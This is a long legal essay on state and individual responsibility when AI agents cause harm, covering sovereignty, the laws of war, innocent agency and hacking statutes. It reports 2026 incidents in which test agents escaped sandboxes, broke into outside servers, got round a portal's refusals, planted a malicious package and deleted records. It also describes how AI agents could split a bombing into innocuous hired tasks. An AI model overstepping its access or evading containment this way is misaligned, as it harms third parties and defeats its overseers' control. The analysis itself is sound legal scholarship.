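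A fairer description of the risk in the hospital case would be that agents with a goal and access to civilian networks might disable a system that blocked them. The cyber unit's test records would then matter a great deal. On that basis, foreseeability is a better test than intent for operations by AI agents, because requiring intent would favour the state that understood its tools least. However, foreseeability is not yet clearly the legal test.

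The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* is more optimistic, arguing that militaries generally know what effects to expect from offensive cyber operations and can design autonomous systems to be lawful. That may be true of malware with a fixed function, such as Stuxnet, but it is less convincing for agents that choose their own steps. A government that adopted this view would also find it hard to argue afterwards that the effects were unforeseeable.

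### The duty to spare civilians

For conduct during the war, B's best claims come from the law of armed conflict. Its main rules on hospitals and civilians are in the Geneva Conventions and the First Additional Protocol, and many also bind states as customary law.

The Protocol forbids making a hospital the object of an attack. B would have to show that A aimed at the hospital, but none of A's officers did. B could argue that the agents chose the hospital's network and that their choice should count as A's, but no court has decided whether a choice made by software can count as the aim this rule requires. States also disagree about whether disabling a network without physical damage is an "attack".

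Hospitals have wider protection, because the parties must also "respect and protect" them. The International Committee of the Red Cross interprets this duty as covering operations that disrupt a hospital's work, even if they are not attacks. B could invoke this duty over the shutdown, though A would argue that it does not extend to interference that nobody knew about.

B's strongest claim concerns precautions. Article 57 of the Protocol requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. Planners must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, choose methods that limit harm to civilians, and call the attack off if they learn that the target is protected. They are judged on what they could reasonably have known and done. B would point out that the unit gave its agents a route out of the logistics network, let them disable systems without asking, and stopped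 them for approval only six times. Officers made those decisions, so B could make this claim without settling whether the agents' own choices count as A's conduct.

If A had listed medical networks as forbidden, tested the agents against them and required approval before any shutdown, the same deaths might not amount to a breach. Whether any officer committed a war crime is a separate question with a stricter test.

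| Rule | What B or C must show about A's state of mind | Hospital in State B | Data centre in neutral State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Nothing | Breach, unless lawful self-defence excuses it | Breach if the damage was lasting, or on the French view if there was any effect |
| Non-intervention | An aim to coerce | No breach | No breach |
| Ban on force | Disputed: intent to use force, or only foreseeable effects | Adds little if A started the war, and self-defence may excuse it if A did not | Possible breach if the effects were serious and foreseeable |
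| Ban on attacking hospitals | An aim to attack the hospital | Hard to prove | Not relevant to an ordinary data centre |
| Duty of precaution | Nothing about intent, only a lack of feasible care | B's strongest claim | Possible if civilians suffered, alongside claims under the law of neutrality |

### Mistakes of fact

A might accept that the shutdown would normally be a breach but argue that it made a mistake. Schmitt reports Marko Milanovic's view that the law of armed conflict and human rights law can excuse an "honest and reasonable" mistake about the facts. Outside those two bodies of law, the position is unsettled. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* would excuse a state that reasonably but wrongly believed it had to defend itself, but the International Court of Justice seemed to disagree in the Oil Platforms case.

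Schmitt would let a mistake excuse a breach only if the rule requires intent and the mistake shows there was no intent. If mistakes excused other breaches, he argues, the victim would bear the loss from someone else's error, because a state owes reparation only for a wrongful act.

Iran took a similar position after the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down in 1988. Iran argued before the Court that the killing was deliberate, and that a mistake would not have made it any less unlawful. Iran and the United States settled in 1996, so the Court never ruled on the point.

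With AI agents, it is also hard to say who made the mistake. Suppose the log shows that the agents labelled the hospital's network as part of the logistics system. The excuse requires a belief held on reasonable grounds, and no officer had any belief about that network. A can rely only on the belief that the agents would stay where the unit sent them. Whether that belief was reasonable depends on the agents' instructions, technical limits and behaviour in tests. The excuse fails if they had strayed in earlier exercises.

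### Whether unpredictability is an excuse

A's remaining argument is that no one could have known what the agents would do. The nearest legal excuse is force majeure. Article 23 of the ILC articles, reproduced in Trans-Lex's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts 2001* (2001), excuses a breach caused by an irresistible force or an unforeseen event that is beyond the state's control and makes it "materially impossible" to comply. A state cannot use the excuse if its own conduct caused the situation or if it had assumed the risk.

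The standard example of force majeure is a storm that drives a military aircraft into foreign airspace, where the pilot cannot obey the rule whatever the government wants. State A, by contrast, could have complied at any time before the launch by keeping the agents inside the logistics network or by not using them, though this would have been less convenient.

A could point out that, under the commentary, a state keeps the excuse if it contributed to the situation unwittingly and in good faith. A could argue this if its agents had an excellent record and failed because of a hidden fault in someone else's hardware. The argument does not fit a plea that agents are unpredictable by nature, because if A knew that when it launched them, it took the risk and can hardly call the result unforeseen. Insisting that nobody can predict such systems would also strengthen B's argument that A should not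 have released them near a hospital.

If an outsider hijacks the agents, A has a better defence. Buchan thinks that a highly sophisticated or unprecedented intervention can break the chain of causation between the deploying state and the harm. Exploiting a weakness that A knew about, or had seen an enemy use before, does not break it.

Unpredictability still helps A against rules that require intent, since it is evidence that nobody wanted the result. It therefore matters a great deal whether the ban on force requires intent.

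### The duty to stop privately run agents

If the volunteers in version 3 acted without A's help, B can claim only that A breached its duty of due diligence. That duty comes from the Corfu Channel case, in which the International Court of Justice described every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to other states' rights.

Schmid and Erceiş (2023), in *The Attribution of Omissions*, criticise governments that present due diligence as an alternative to the ordinary law of state responsibility. A breach of due diligence is an omission, and states commit omissions through their own police, ministries and cyber agencies. B therefore has to prove that A's authorities should have acted and did not, but it does not have to prove who launched the agents or that A controlled them.

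Knowledge triggers the duty, but control of the territory does not by itself prove knowledge, as with the mines off Albania. A's government might learn of the volunteers' operation from B's warning, its own monitoring or a provider's report. A company's knowledge does not automatically count as the state's. If the volunteers run a downloaded model on their own machines, perhaps nobody outside the group knows of the operation until the hospital goes offline.

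A is responsible only if it was also able to act, and not if it took reasonable measures and the harm happened anyway. Under the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, taking weak measures when better ones were feasible can also be a breach. If B sends A the address of a server and the attack continues for three days, A needs to explain why. But if the agents finish their 6,000 actions overnight and B's warning arrives the next morning, A has little left to stop.

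The timing makes prevention important, but it is the most contested part of the duty. B would like to argue that, before anything happened, A should have regulated AI agents, required providers to report misuse and watched known hacker groups. Some treaties, such as those on human rights, do impose preventive duties, but Schmid and Erceiş acknowledge that it is controversial whether the general duty includes prevention.

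Governments also disagree about whether the general duty binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a group of UN governmental experts included a similar commitment in a list of voluntary norms. The United Kingdom concluded in 2021 that state practice had not yet established a binding rule specific to cyber operations, and Israel has expressed similar doubts. France, Germany and the Netherlands regard the duty as binding.

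The second group has the better legal argument, because the Corfu Channel rule concerns territory, and servers are on a state's territory just as mines are in its territorial waters. The doubters would have to show that states made an exception for computers. Even if the rule applies, that does not settle how much monitoring or regulation the duty requires of B, and no international court has yet decided a case about it in cyberspace.

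### Helping another state

State C might also be responsible if it had supplied A's cyber unit with the agents or the computers they ran on. Article 16 of the ILC articles makes a state responsible for aiding or assisting another state's wrongful act if the assisting state knew the circumstances of the act and the act would also have been wrongful if the assisting state had committed it. The International Court of Justice treated this rule as customary law in the Bosnia case. The rule applies only to help that one state gives another, so it does not cover C's help to the volunteers in version 3.

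The text requires knowledge, but under the commentary the assisting state must also have intended to make the wrongful act easier. States and scholars still disagree about whether knowledge alone is enough. On either view, C is probably not responsible if it supplied general-purpose agents to an ally and knew only that such systems sometimes misbehave. According to the commentary, a state that gives aid does not normally assume the risk that the recipient will use it unlawfully.

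C's position is worse if it keeps supplying the agents after learning that A's unit routinely lets them disable hospitals, because it would then be knowingly helping a pattern of violations continue. C would be responsible only for its own assistance, so B would have to show how much the agents or computers contributed to the harm.

### What State A would owe

Under Article 30 of the ILC articles, a state that has broken a rule must end the breach if it is continuing. If the circumstances require, it must also offer assurances that it will not repeat the breach. To end a breach carried out by AI agents, A would have to find every copy still running, including copies on rented servers, withdraw their credentials and remove any access they left behind in the hospital's systems.

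A must also make full reparation for the injury it caused. It should first restore what it can, such as the hospital's network and records. It owes compensation for harm it cannot undo, including the deaths, and may owe an acknowledgement or apology. If the copying of the logistics files was lawful, B cannot demand the files back merely because the same agents shut down a hospital.

A state that proves a breach may still receive no compensation. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent genocide but awarded Bosnia no money. The Court required a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the harm, and it could not conclude that action by Serbia would have prevented the massacre at Srebrenica. B would face the same problem in a due diligence claim, because it would have to show that A's police could have stopped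 the agents in time.

Claims also take years. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda in 1999, won in 2005, and was awarded 325 million dollars in 2022, though it had asked for more than 11 billion.

Often no court can hear the case. The International Court of Justice needs both states to consent, and A may have done so in advance through a treaty but is unlikely to do so during a war. Governments sometimes pay without admitting that they broke the law. The United States paid China 28 million dollars for the damage to its Belgrade embassy and 4.5 million for the people killed and injured. A similar settlement may be the best B can realistically get, but it would leave the legal questions about the agents unanswered.

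### Countermeasures

Without a court, B may put pressure on A by suspending obligations that it owes A, such as those under a trade agreement. These countermeasures must aim to make A stop or pay, not to punish it. They must be proportionate to the injury and may not involve force or breach humanitarian rules, so B cannot shut down one of A's hospitals in return. Since the two countries are already at war, B may have few peacetime obligations left to suspend.

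In peacetime, an injured state might want its AI agents to take countermeasures automatically. Schmitt identifies three difficulties. An agent may cause more harm than proportionality allows. The injured state must normally call on the responsible state to comply and give notice before acting, though the rules permit urgent measures and several governments reject the notice requirement where giving notice would defeat the purpose of the countermeasure. The injured state must also correctly identify who was responsible. According to the commentary, a state that takes countermeasures "acts at its peril", and most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts agreed that even a reasonable mistake is no excuse.

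An automatic response can also spread to a third state. If B's agents attack A's servers and also permanently disable machines in State C, the countermeasure excuses the harm to A but not the harm to C. On Schmitt's view, B has violated C's sovereignty and owes C reparation, even if nobody in B foresaw the spread.

Other states could add to the pressure on A, but it is unclear whether they may take countermeasures on B's behalf. Estonia said in 2019 that states not directly injured may do so to support the victim of a cyber operation, while France rejected the idea the same year. B's allies can still impose lawful sanctions, such as refusing visas or ending voluntary aid, without having to prove who was responsible for the agents.

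## People and machines used as unwitting instruments of a crime

Prosecutors will want to know whether any individual committed a crime, whatever State A owes State B. The courier who delivered the device suspected nothing, and the software that shut down the hospital network cannot be prosecuted. Courts have dealt with unsuspecting helpers since at least the sixteenth century, mostly in poisoning cases, under a rule called innocent agency. The rule treats a person who uses a blameless person to commit a crime as having committed the crime themselves. Here, "agent" means someone who acts for another, not software.

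### How innocent agency works

In the English case of Michael, from 1840, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opium preparation, and said it was medicine. The nurse put it aside, but the nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother, whom lawyers call the principal, intended the death and so had the mental element of murder. The boy performed the act, but he didn't know it was poison and was too young to commit a crime. The law treated his act as hers, and she was guilty of murder.

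Prosecutors needed the rule because, according to *The Doctrine of Innocent Agency* (Alldridge, 1990), an accomplice in English law could be guilty only if the person who did the act was guilty too. A poisoner who acted through a child or a dupe would therefore have gone free, so the courts treated the poisoner as the perpetrator.

Australia's federal Criminal Code includes the rule in section 11.3. A person commits an offence if they have the mental element for each part of it and "procure" conduct by another person that would have been an offence had they done it themselves. The Attorney-General's Department's *Innocent agency*, an official guide to the section, explains that procuring conduct means intentionally bringing it about. A passenger who keeps giving a driver drinks only helps the driver to commit an offence, but one who secretly spikes the driver's drink procures it. Prosecutors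 do not have to prove that the other person was innocent, which helps when they cannot tell how much a courier knew.

Many modern cases involve carriers. According to the guide, a smuggler who uses an unwitting carrier commits the offence when the carrier enters Australia with the drugs. It cites White v Ridley, a 1978 case in which the High Court of Australia upheld the conviction of a man who, according to Student Law Notes' *White v Ridley*, had tried and failed to stop an airline from bringing his drugs into the country. Someone who launches AI agents on a criminal task and then regrets it could be in the same position if the stop command arrives too late.

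A sender may still be liable when police intervene. In *Pinkstone v The Queen* (2004), a man sent drugs from Sydney to Perth by air courier. Police intercepted the package, and a police agent handed it to the intended recipient. The parties disputed whether the acts of the courier and the police agent counted as the sender's, and the High Court of Australia dismissed his appeal.

### Crimes that the principal could not commit personally

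The rule is harder to apply if the principal could not have committed the crime alone. In the 1975 English case *Cogan and Leak*, Leak had brought his drunken friend Cogan home to have intercourse with Leak's wife, who did not consent. The jury convicted Cogan of rape and Leak of aiding and abetting it. According to Quimbee's *Regina v. Cogan and Leak*, the jury thought Cogan's belief that she consented was unreasonable, but the Court of Appeal overturned his conviction because English law then excused an honest belief, even an unreasonable one.

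The court upheld Leak's conviction. In its view the wife had been raped whatever Cogan believed, and Leak had used him, in the words of *Regina v Cogan and Another*, as "a means to procure a criminal purpose". The court added that prosecutors could have charged Leak as the perpetrator, even though English law did not then allow the conviction of a husband for raping his wife. (The House of Lords abolished that immunity in 1991.)

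The Australian section does not allow this last step. The principal is guilty only if the conduct would have been an offence had the principal engaged in it, so a principal with a personal exemption is not guilty. The guide gives the example of someone who is not an official but threatens a federal official into abusing public office. If the offence applies only to officials, innocent agency does not make the person who made the threats guilty of it.

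Under American federal law, by contrast, a person who lacks the status that a crime requires can be convicted of causing someone else to do the prohibited act. Section 2(b) of title 18 of the United States Code punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be an offence if "directly performed by him or another", and the words "or another" cover such a person. In United States v. Ruffin (1979), which *Operational Agency* cites, a federal appeals court applied the section to an outsider who had caused the head of a publicly funded agency to misapply its money.

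### Alldridge's objection

Alldridge wants people like Leak convicted but objects to the method. Under the principle of legality, courts may punish only conduct that the law has already defined as a crime. An indictment naming Leak as the perpetrator would have had to describe Cogan's act as Leak's own, but the law at the time did not treat that act as rape if Leak performed it.

Alldridge's main argument rests on the distinction between result-crimes and conduct-crimes. Murder is a result-crime, since it punishes anyone who causes a death with the required intent. Innocent agency is harmless but unnecessary there, because the mother in Michael caused a death that she intended, and the boy was a link in the chain of causes. Theft and burglary are conduct-crimes, which punish a particular act. A court relies on a fiction if it convicts Fagin, who trains child pickpockets in Dickens's *Oliver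 Twist*, as though he had taken each handkerchief himself. The fiction also creates a timing problem, because the law usually requires the act and the mental element to coincide, and Fagin might be asleep when the boy takes the handkerchief.

He proposes convicting such people as accomplices. An accomplice's guilt should depend on whether the other person did something the law forbids, even if that person has an excuse. On this approach, Leak aided a rape and Fagin procured thefts.

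The solution works less well for machines. A child who steals breaks a rule addressed to people, even if the child is too young for a court to punish, but a robot breaks no such rule, so a burglar who sends one in is not assisting a perpetrator's wrongful act. Prosecutors would have to show that the burglar committed the crime directly, or find another offence. Alldridge doubted that a burglar who sends a child, a monkey or a robot into a building has "entered" it. He relied on a 1911 case in which a man who sent his dog on to someone else's land had not entered it himself.

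### Committing a crime through another person

Under Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, a person can commit a crime alone, jointly with others or "through another person, regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) traces this last form to a German doctrine about the "man behind" the perpetrator. Its test is who had control over the crime, meaning the power to decide whether and how it happened.

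A person who pulls the trigger has control over the crime, as does anyone whose contribution to a common plan is so essential that the plan would collapse without it. A person may also control a crime by dominating whoever carries it out. This can happen when the other person is ignorant of the facts, as in innocent agency, but the doctrine also covers leaders of organisations whose members carry out orders almost automatically. The main difference from innocent agency is that these subordinates may be fully guilty themselves. The International Criminal Court first explored this form of control in 2008, when it confirmed charges against the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga.

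A fleet of AI agents looks like an extreme case of such an organisation, since its operator can replace any agent with an identical copy. But AI agents sometimes break their instructions, and an operator who cannot count on obedience has less control than the doctrine assumes. The Statute also refers to another "person". Article 22 forbids extending the definition of a crime by analogy, and a defendant would urge the Court to read "person" just as strictly.

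### Whether software can be the innocent agent

Several scholars think an AI system can be an innocent agent. It acts without guilt, as the boy in Michael did, and the phrase "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible" might seem to describe it. *Operational Agency* calls AI the "quintessential" innocent agent.

Coco disagrees because an AI system is not a person, at least for now. It is only an instrument, so the human who uses it to commit a crime is the direct perpetrator. On this view, a commander who uses an autonomous weapon to kill civilians is in the same position as one who uses a rifle. Coco adds that the choice between the two views matters little, since the human is a perpetrator either way.

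Coco's reading fits the texts better. The Rome Statute and the Australian Code both refer to another person. The American section refers only to causing an act, so it can cover software without anyone having to decide software's legal status. Many computer crimes can be prosecuted without the doctrine. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, for example, applies to someone who "causes a computer to perform any function" in order to gain unauthorised access, which covers an operator who launches AI agents against a network.

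Whether someone commits a crime directly or through others sometimes matters more than Coco allows. In one of Coco's hypothetical cases, a cyber specialist secretly corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it mistakes hospitals for military targets. The enemy's soldiers, unaware of this, use the system and hit civilians. Coco would treat the specialist as a direct perpetrator, assuming that corrupting the data counts as an "attack", which is open to challenge. If the specialist instead committed the crime through the soldiers, their strike would be the attack. The text allows this because the soldiers are people.

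| Crime | If the software is a tool | If the software is an innocent agent | Does the label matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | The operator is guilty if they intended the death and caused it | The same | No |
| Unauthorised access to a network | The operator is guilty under the ordinary definition | The same | No |
| Burglary by robot | The operator is guilty only if sending in a tool counts as entering | The robot's entry could count as the operator's | Yes |
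| Offence that only an official can commit | The operator must be an official | The same in Australia, though American law may allow a conviction if the agent has official status | Hardly, because software holds no office |
| Conspiracy between one operator and the AI agents | No crime, because an agreement needs two people | No crime, because an innocent agent agrees to nothing | No |

As the last row shows, prosecutors lose the conspiracy charge when software replaces all of a person's human accomplices. Five people who plan an intrusion can be guilty of conspiracy before they touch a computer. One person who uses software in place of the other four can't be guilty of conspiracy, but may be guilty of an attempt once the operation is under way.

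Calling the software a tool or an agent does not supply a missing mental element. An operator who neither wanted nor foresaw the hospital shutdown did not intend it, whichever label a court uses.

### The operational agency proposal

*Operational Agency* tries to address the mental element by using an AI system's design as evidence about the people behind it. The goals built into the system are evidence of intent, its ability to predict outcomes is evidence of what its makers and users could foresee, and its safeguards are evidence of how much care they took. A diagram links developers, deployers, users and systems, and weights each link by how much it contributed to the harm. The paper calls this a "permeable" legal fiction because a court looks through the software to the people, whereas legal personhood for AI could shield them.

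In the invented example, the instruction to copy logistics files would be evidence against an intent to harm a hospital. If the log recorded that an AI agent classified the network as medical before shutting it down, that entry would be evidence that the harm was foreseeable. The lack of a block on medical networks would be evidence of carelessness.

The method is a useful list of what to look for, but a weak way to prove a crime. None of its five case studies is a criminal prosecution. They concern a self-driving car that dragged a pedestrian, discrimination in housing and in hiring, police stops based on automated gunshot alerts, and alleged price-fixing by landlords who used the same rent-setting software. Civil courts in such cases can often ask what a careful company should have foreseen, but for most serious crimes a prosecutor has to prove what the defendant actually intended or knew.

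The paper supports its approach with an American rule that lets courts combine what different employees know and treat the total as the company's knowledge. That rule applies to companies and does not let a court treat an operator as knowing the contents of a log they never read. If the operator read the log's line about a medical network and let the AI agents continue, the line is ordinary evidence of knowledge. If the operator deliberately avoided looking, an American court might find wilful blindness, which the law treats as knowledge.

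*Operational Agency* goes too far in its treatment of training data. It argues that developers who train a system on data reflecting known risks cannot later claim ignorance of them. A language model trains on much of the internet, which includes discussion of almost every danger, so the principle would treat its developer as knowing about almost any harm the model might cause. The paper leaves the limits of this principle to the courts.

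The proposal also concedes that some new behaviour may not be traceable to any design choice. Under its method, nobody is at fault if the harm was not reasonably foreseeable and the safeguards were sound. That is fair, but it leaves the responsibility gap open in the cases where it is widest. The method also depends on courts obtaining records, which would be difficult if the deployer is a foreign cyber unit or a volunteer with a downloaded model.

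### AI agents that hire people

Software can also give the orders. The website RentAHuman was launched to let AI agents advertise paid jobs for people. According to Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*, the tasks include delivering items, photographing places and attending meetings. In February 2026 one AI agent advertised for somebody to bring its user a cold Pepsi at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30. Some users have called the site a scam, so it may not show how often AI agents really hire people, but it does show that such hiring doesn't require advanced robotics.

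*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines what happens when the work is part of a crime, using three main scenarios. In the first, a user who intends no crime tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people online to found a company and run meetings. In the second, the user is hidden behind a shell company or similar device, and nobody can tell whether the user ordered the crime or the software went wrong. In the third, a team of AI agents instruct one another and hire people, and each branch knows only its own part of the plan, like the cells of a terrorist organisation.

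Krook's clearest example of how this protects the workers is a planned bombing. An AI agent pays one person to buy fertiliser, another to buy a backpack and others to rent storage, find the location of a sports event and buy tickets for it. Each job is legal, and no worker has any reason to suspect a bomb. English law requires an accomplice to know at least the essential facts that make the main act a crime. None of the five knows those facts, and the law does not combine what they know, so none of them would be guilty even if investigators arrested all five and reconstructed the plot.

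Human criminals have long divided work in this way, but somebody at the top knew the whole plan, and the doctrine of innocent agency made that person responsible for it. The same applies to Krook's bomber, because the user ordered the attack. In the pyramid scheme, the user did not know the plan, and the AI agent that had it has no mind that the law recognises. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *AI crime* reserves the term "AI crime" for such cases, in which an AI agent breaks the law while pursuing its goal in a way that conflicts with its developers' or users' intentions, or with ethical norms.

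Gaps of this kind existed before AI. In a 1940 English case, a bus conductor carelessly gave a driver the wrong directions, and the driver followed them without being careless himself. The driver was therefore not guilty of careless driving. The conductor could not be guilty of that offence, because only drivers could commit it, or of helping the driver, who had committed no offence.

Krook considers four parties in each of five scenarios (the other two involve a deliberately criminal user and a group of users) and finds somebody clearly liable in only one of the twenty outcomes. This count exaggerates the problem, because one of the four parties is always the AI agent, which no current law could convict. The difficulty in the second scenario is also mostly a lack of evidence, since a hidden user who ordered the crime is guilty and only needs to be found.

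Krook also suggests that a criminal user is responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as possible. That was the English rule for accomplices until 2016, when the UK Supreme Court held in the Jogee case that foresight is only evidence of intent.

To close the gap, Krook would make users and workers strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for commonly known risks, and would make it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. The case for strict liability is much weaker for workers than for users, because a user decides what tools and money the AI agents have, whereas the person who bought the backpack had nothing to investigate. Krook's milder suggestion, a duty to make reasonable checks when a job looks suspicious, would apply to a worker who accepts a large unexplained transfer but not to the person who bought the backpack.

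### The courier

The invented example leaves open who thought of using a courier. Suppose the device is a small transmitter that gives the AI agents a way into B's logistics network, and that the operator told them to hire somebody local to deliver it. The operator intended the intrusion and caused the unwitting courier to make the delivery. Innocent agency applies in its usual form because the courier is a person. The AI agents passed on an order, much as a letter would, and it does not matter that the operator never learned the courier's name.

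As with the copying of the files, B could prosecute the volunteers in version 3 for this but probably not the soldiers in version 1. B's claim to jurisdiction is stronger here because the delivery took place on its territory. If the device were a bomb meant for civilians, the soldiers would lose their immunity, and the Rome Statute's words "through another person" would fit the courier exactly.

If the operator asked only for the files, and the AI agents decided for themselves that they needed a transmitter and a courier, the Australian section may not apply, because the operator did not intentionally bring about the courier's act. The operator could still be charged with unauthorised access, having wanted the agents to get into the network and caused it by launching them. It rarely matters in law whether a crime happened by the expected route. The mother in Michael never planned for a five-year-old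 to give the dose. The Australian guide uses her case to illustrate innocent agency, but Alldridge's explanation fits it better, because the mother caused the death she intended.

The result changes if the delivery was a separate crime. For example, the AI agents might send the courier a forged pass to get into a military building. If the courier believes the pass is genuine and the operator knows nothing about it, no one has the intent or knowledge that forgery offences usually require. No one can be guilty unless the offence covers recklessness or negligence and the operator was reckless or negligent in giving the AI agents money and freedom to act.

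An operator who learned of the courier in time is in a worse legal position. If one of the six approval requests mentioned the delivery and the operator agreed, the case is the same as if the operator had asked for a courier. If the operator saw the booking in a live log and did nothing, Coco's discussion of omissions applies: a user who knowingly lets an AI system continue may be a perpetrator if the law placed them under a duty to stop it. Until prosecutors have the operator's instructions and the approval records, the courier may be the only suspect in custody. Krook warns that police may be tempted to pursue the worker when they can't find anyone else.

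The courier is not guilty if the job looked ordinary. Unusually high pay, a request to hide the device or an instruction to lie to a guard would make the courier's ignorance harder to believe, and a courier who suspected a crime and chose not to ask may be treated as having known. If the AI agents said the box contained untaxed cigarettes, the courier might be guilty of a minor smuggling offence and the operator of a far more serious crime. In the English case of Richards, a woman paid two men to beat up her husband, they hurt him less than she had intended, and the Court of Appeal reduced her conviction to match theirs. The House of Lords disapproved of that decision in 1987, so the courier's lesser guilt should no longer limit the operator's.

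## Criminal fault when agents go beyond their instructions

Innocent agency makes an operator guilty of a crime that the operator wanted. In several cases that became public in 2026, however, the operator wanted something lawful, or a lesser crime, and the AI agents went further. Whether anyone is guilty then depends on what people asked for, what they knew, and how much fault the offence requires.

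### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and blocked their access to the open internet, except through one controlled link. The models got out of the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for answers to the test. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that the intrusion involved roughly 17,000 actions in under two days.

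Nobody at OpenAI had asked for this, but some staff had seen warning signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May a team noticed agents using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know that the agents had found a way to exchange messages, and the tests resumed within days. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. One agent's recorded reasoning described the attack as "arguably unauthorized", but apparently nobody read it in time. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said on 31 July that the company would not take legal action for the time being.

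Two other incidents involved OpenAI's agents. In one, the agents took over a German online encyclopedia in the spring and turned it into a reference work for other agents, according to B.T.'s *Sværm af AI-agenter kaprede tysk hjemmeside i hidtil ukendt hændelse* (2026), which cites Reuters. B.T. does not mention the agents' task or any legal action, but reports that OpenAI officials kept the episode quiet for weeks.

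On 18 June, an OpenAI research team asked an internal model to look up public spending on medicines. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAI-Agent knackt Australiens Medicare-Portal* that an Australian government statistics portal refused the agent's requests several times and that the agent found a way round. A prosecutor would want to know whether anyone on the team saw the refusals. *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (SBS News, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the government only in September and apologised on 29 September. Compton (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and that Australian investigations were continuing on 23 September.

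Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and a fourth in September. In each, staff had given a Claude model a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a secret from a target machine in a fictional scenario. They told the model that it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected. The instructions did not say which systems the model could attack. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Another attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and deleted some of its records. A third broke into outside accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real. The last broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

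Anthropic had transcripts of every run, but its staff found the incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. The company first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but in September it attributed the models' conduct to biased reasoning and "recklessness", meaning a willingness to take harmful actions to finish a task. In criminal law, recklessness is a person's state of mind, so Anthropic's finding about its models does not show that any employee was reckless.

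Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes the smallest incident, in which an Australian man's AI assistant used a flaw in a gym's booking system to reserve classes months beyond the normal limit. He then asked it to move him up a waiting list, and it cancelled a stranger's reservation. Axios mentions no criminal charge or civil claim.

Tucker's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (24 September 2026) reported that the FBI had announced no investigation into the break-ins by American companies' models. FBI director Kash Patel had suggested to Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create such models to commit crimes.

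### Four degrees of fault

American lawyers often use the four degrees of fault in the Model Penal Code, a template that many states have drawn on. A person acts purposely, or intentionally, if they aim at a result, and knowingly if they are practically certain of it. They act recklessly if they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and take it anyway. They act negligently if they fail to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Other legal systems draw the lines between these degrees slightly differently.

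An operator who launched the agents to close the hospital acted with intent. If tests had shown that the agents disabled every civilian network they reached, the operator acted with knowledge. An operator who had seen this happen in a few tests and launched them anyway was reckless. One who never thought about hospitals may have been negligent.

The law professor Ryan Calo told eNCA that a prosecution over Hugging Face would need at least recklessness, which he described as being substantially certain that the crime would occur. That description is closer to knowledge. The Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness requires much less certainty.

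### What hacking offences require

A statute can require one degree of fault for an act and a lower one for its result. Two offences in the main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, apply when a person intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and damage results. One requires recklessness about the damage, and the other requires no fault about it. The Act also punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information, and anyone who knowingly sends code or a command and intentionally causes damage.

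In 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that crashed computers across the early internet. He had not meant to crash them, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had intended to enter computers without authorisation, and the law did not require him to intend the damage.

Cohen and colleagues argue that a company could be liable for reckless damage if it disabled a powerful model's safeguards and left it some route to the internet. They overlook the requirement of intentional access. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI's staff, by the company's account, meant the models to solve exercises inside its own systems. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told Tucker it would be hard to attribute an AI agent's deliberate act to the company. But Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor,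 thought prosecutors do have statutes they can use against a company that tests its agents recklessly.

On 4 August a federal appeals court considered who "accesses" a computer when an AI agent connects to it. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose web browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users. Writing for the court, Smith (2026) held in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that the assistant was a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. The court lifted a preliminary order against Perplexity but confined its ruling to the facts, and did not decide whether a developer with more control over an agent could itself gain access. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) observes that the difficulty is working out which person did the accessing. OpenAI and Anthropic were both the developers and the users of their agents, so they could not argue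 that a customer had accessed the computers, but prosecutors would still have to show that someone intended the access.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar structure. Its basic offence requires an intent to gain access, although the person need not have any particular computer in mind. The offence of impairing a computer's operation requires only recklessness about the impairment. An offence added in 2015 covers unauthorised acts that cause serious damage, including loss of life. It also requires only recklessness about the damage, and its maximum sentence is life imprisonment. All three offences, however, require the person to know that the act is unauthorised.

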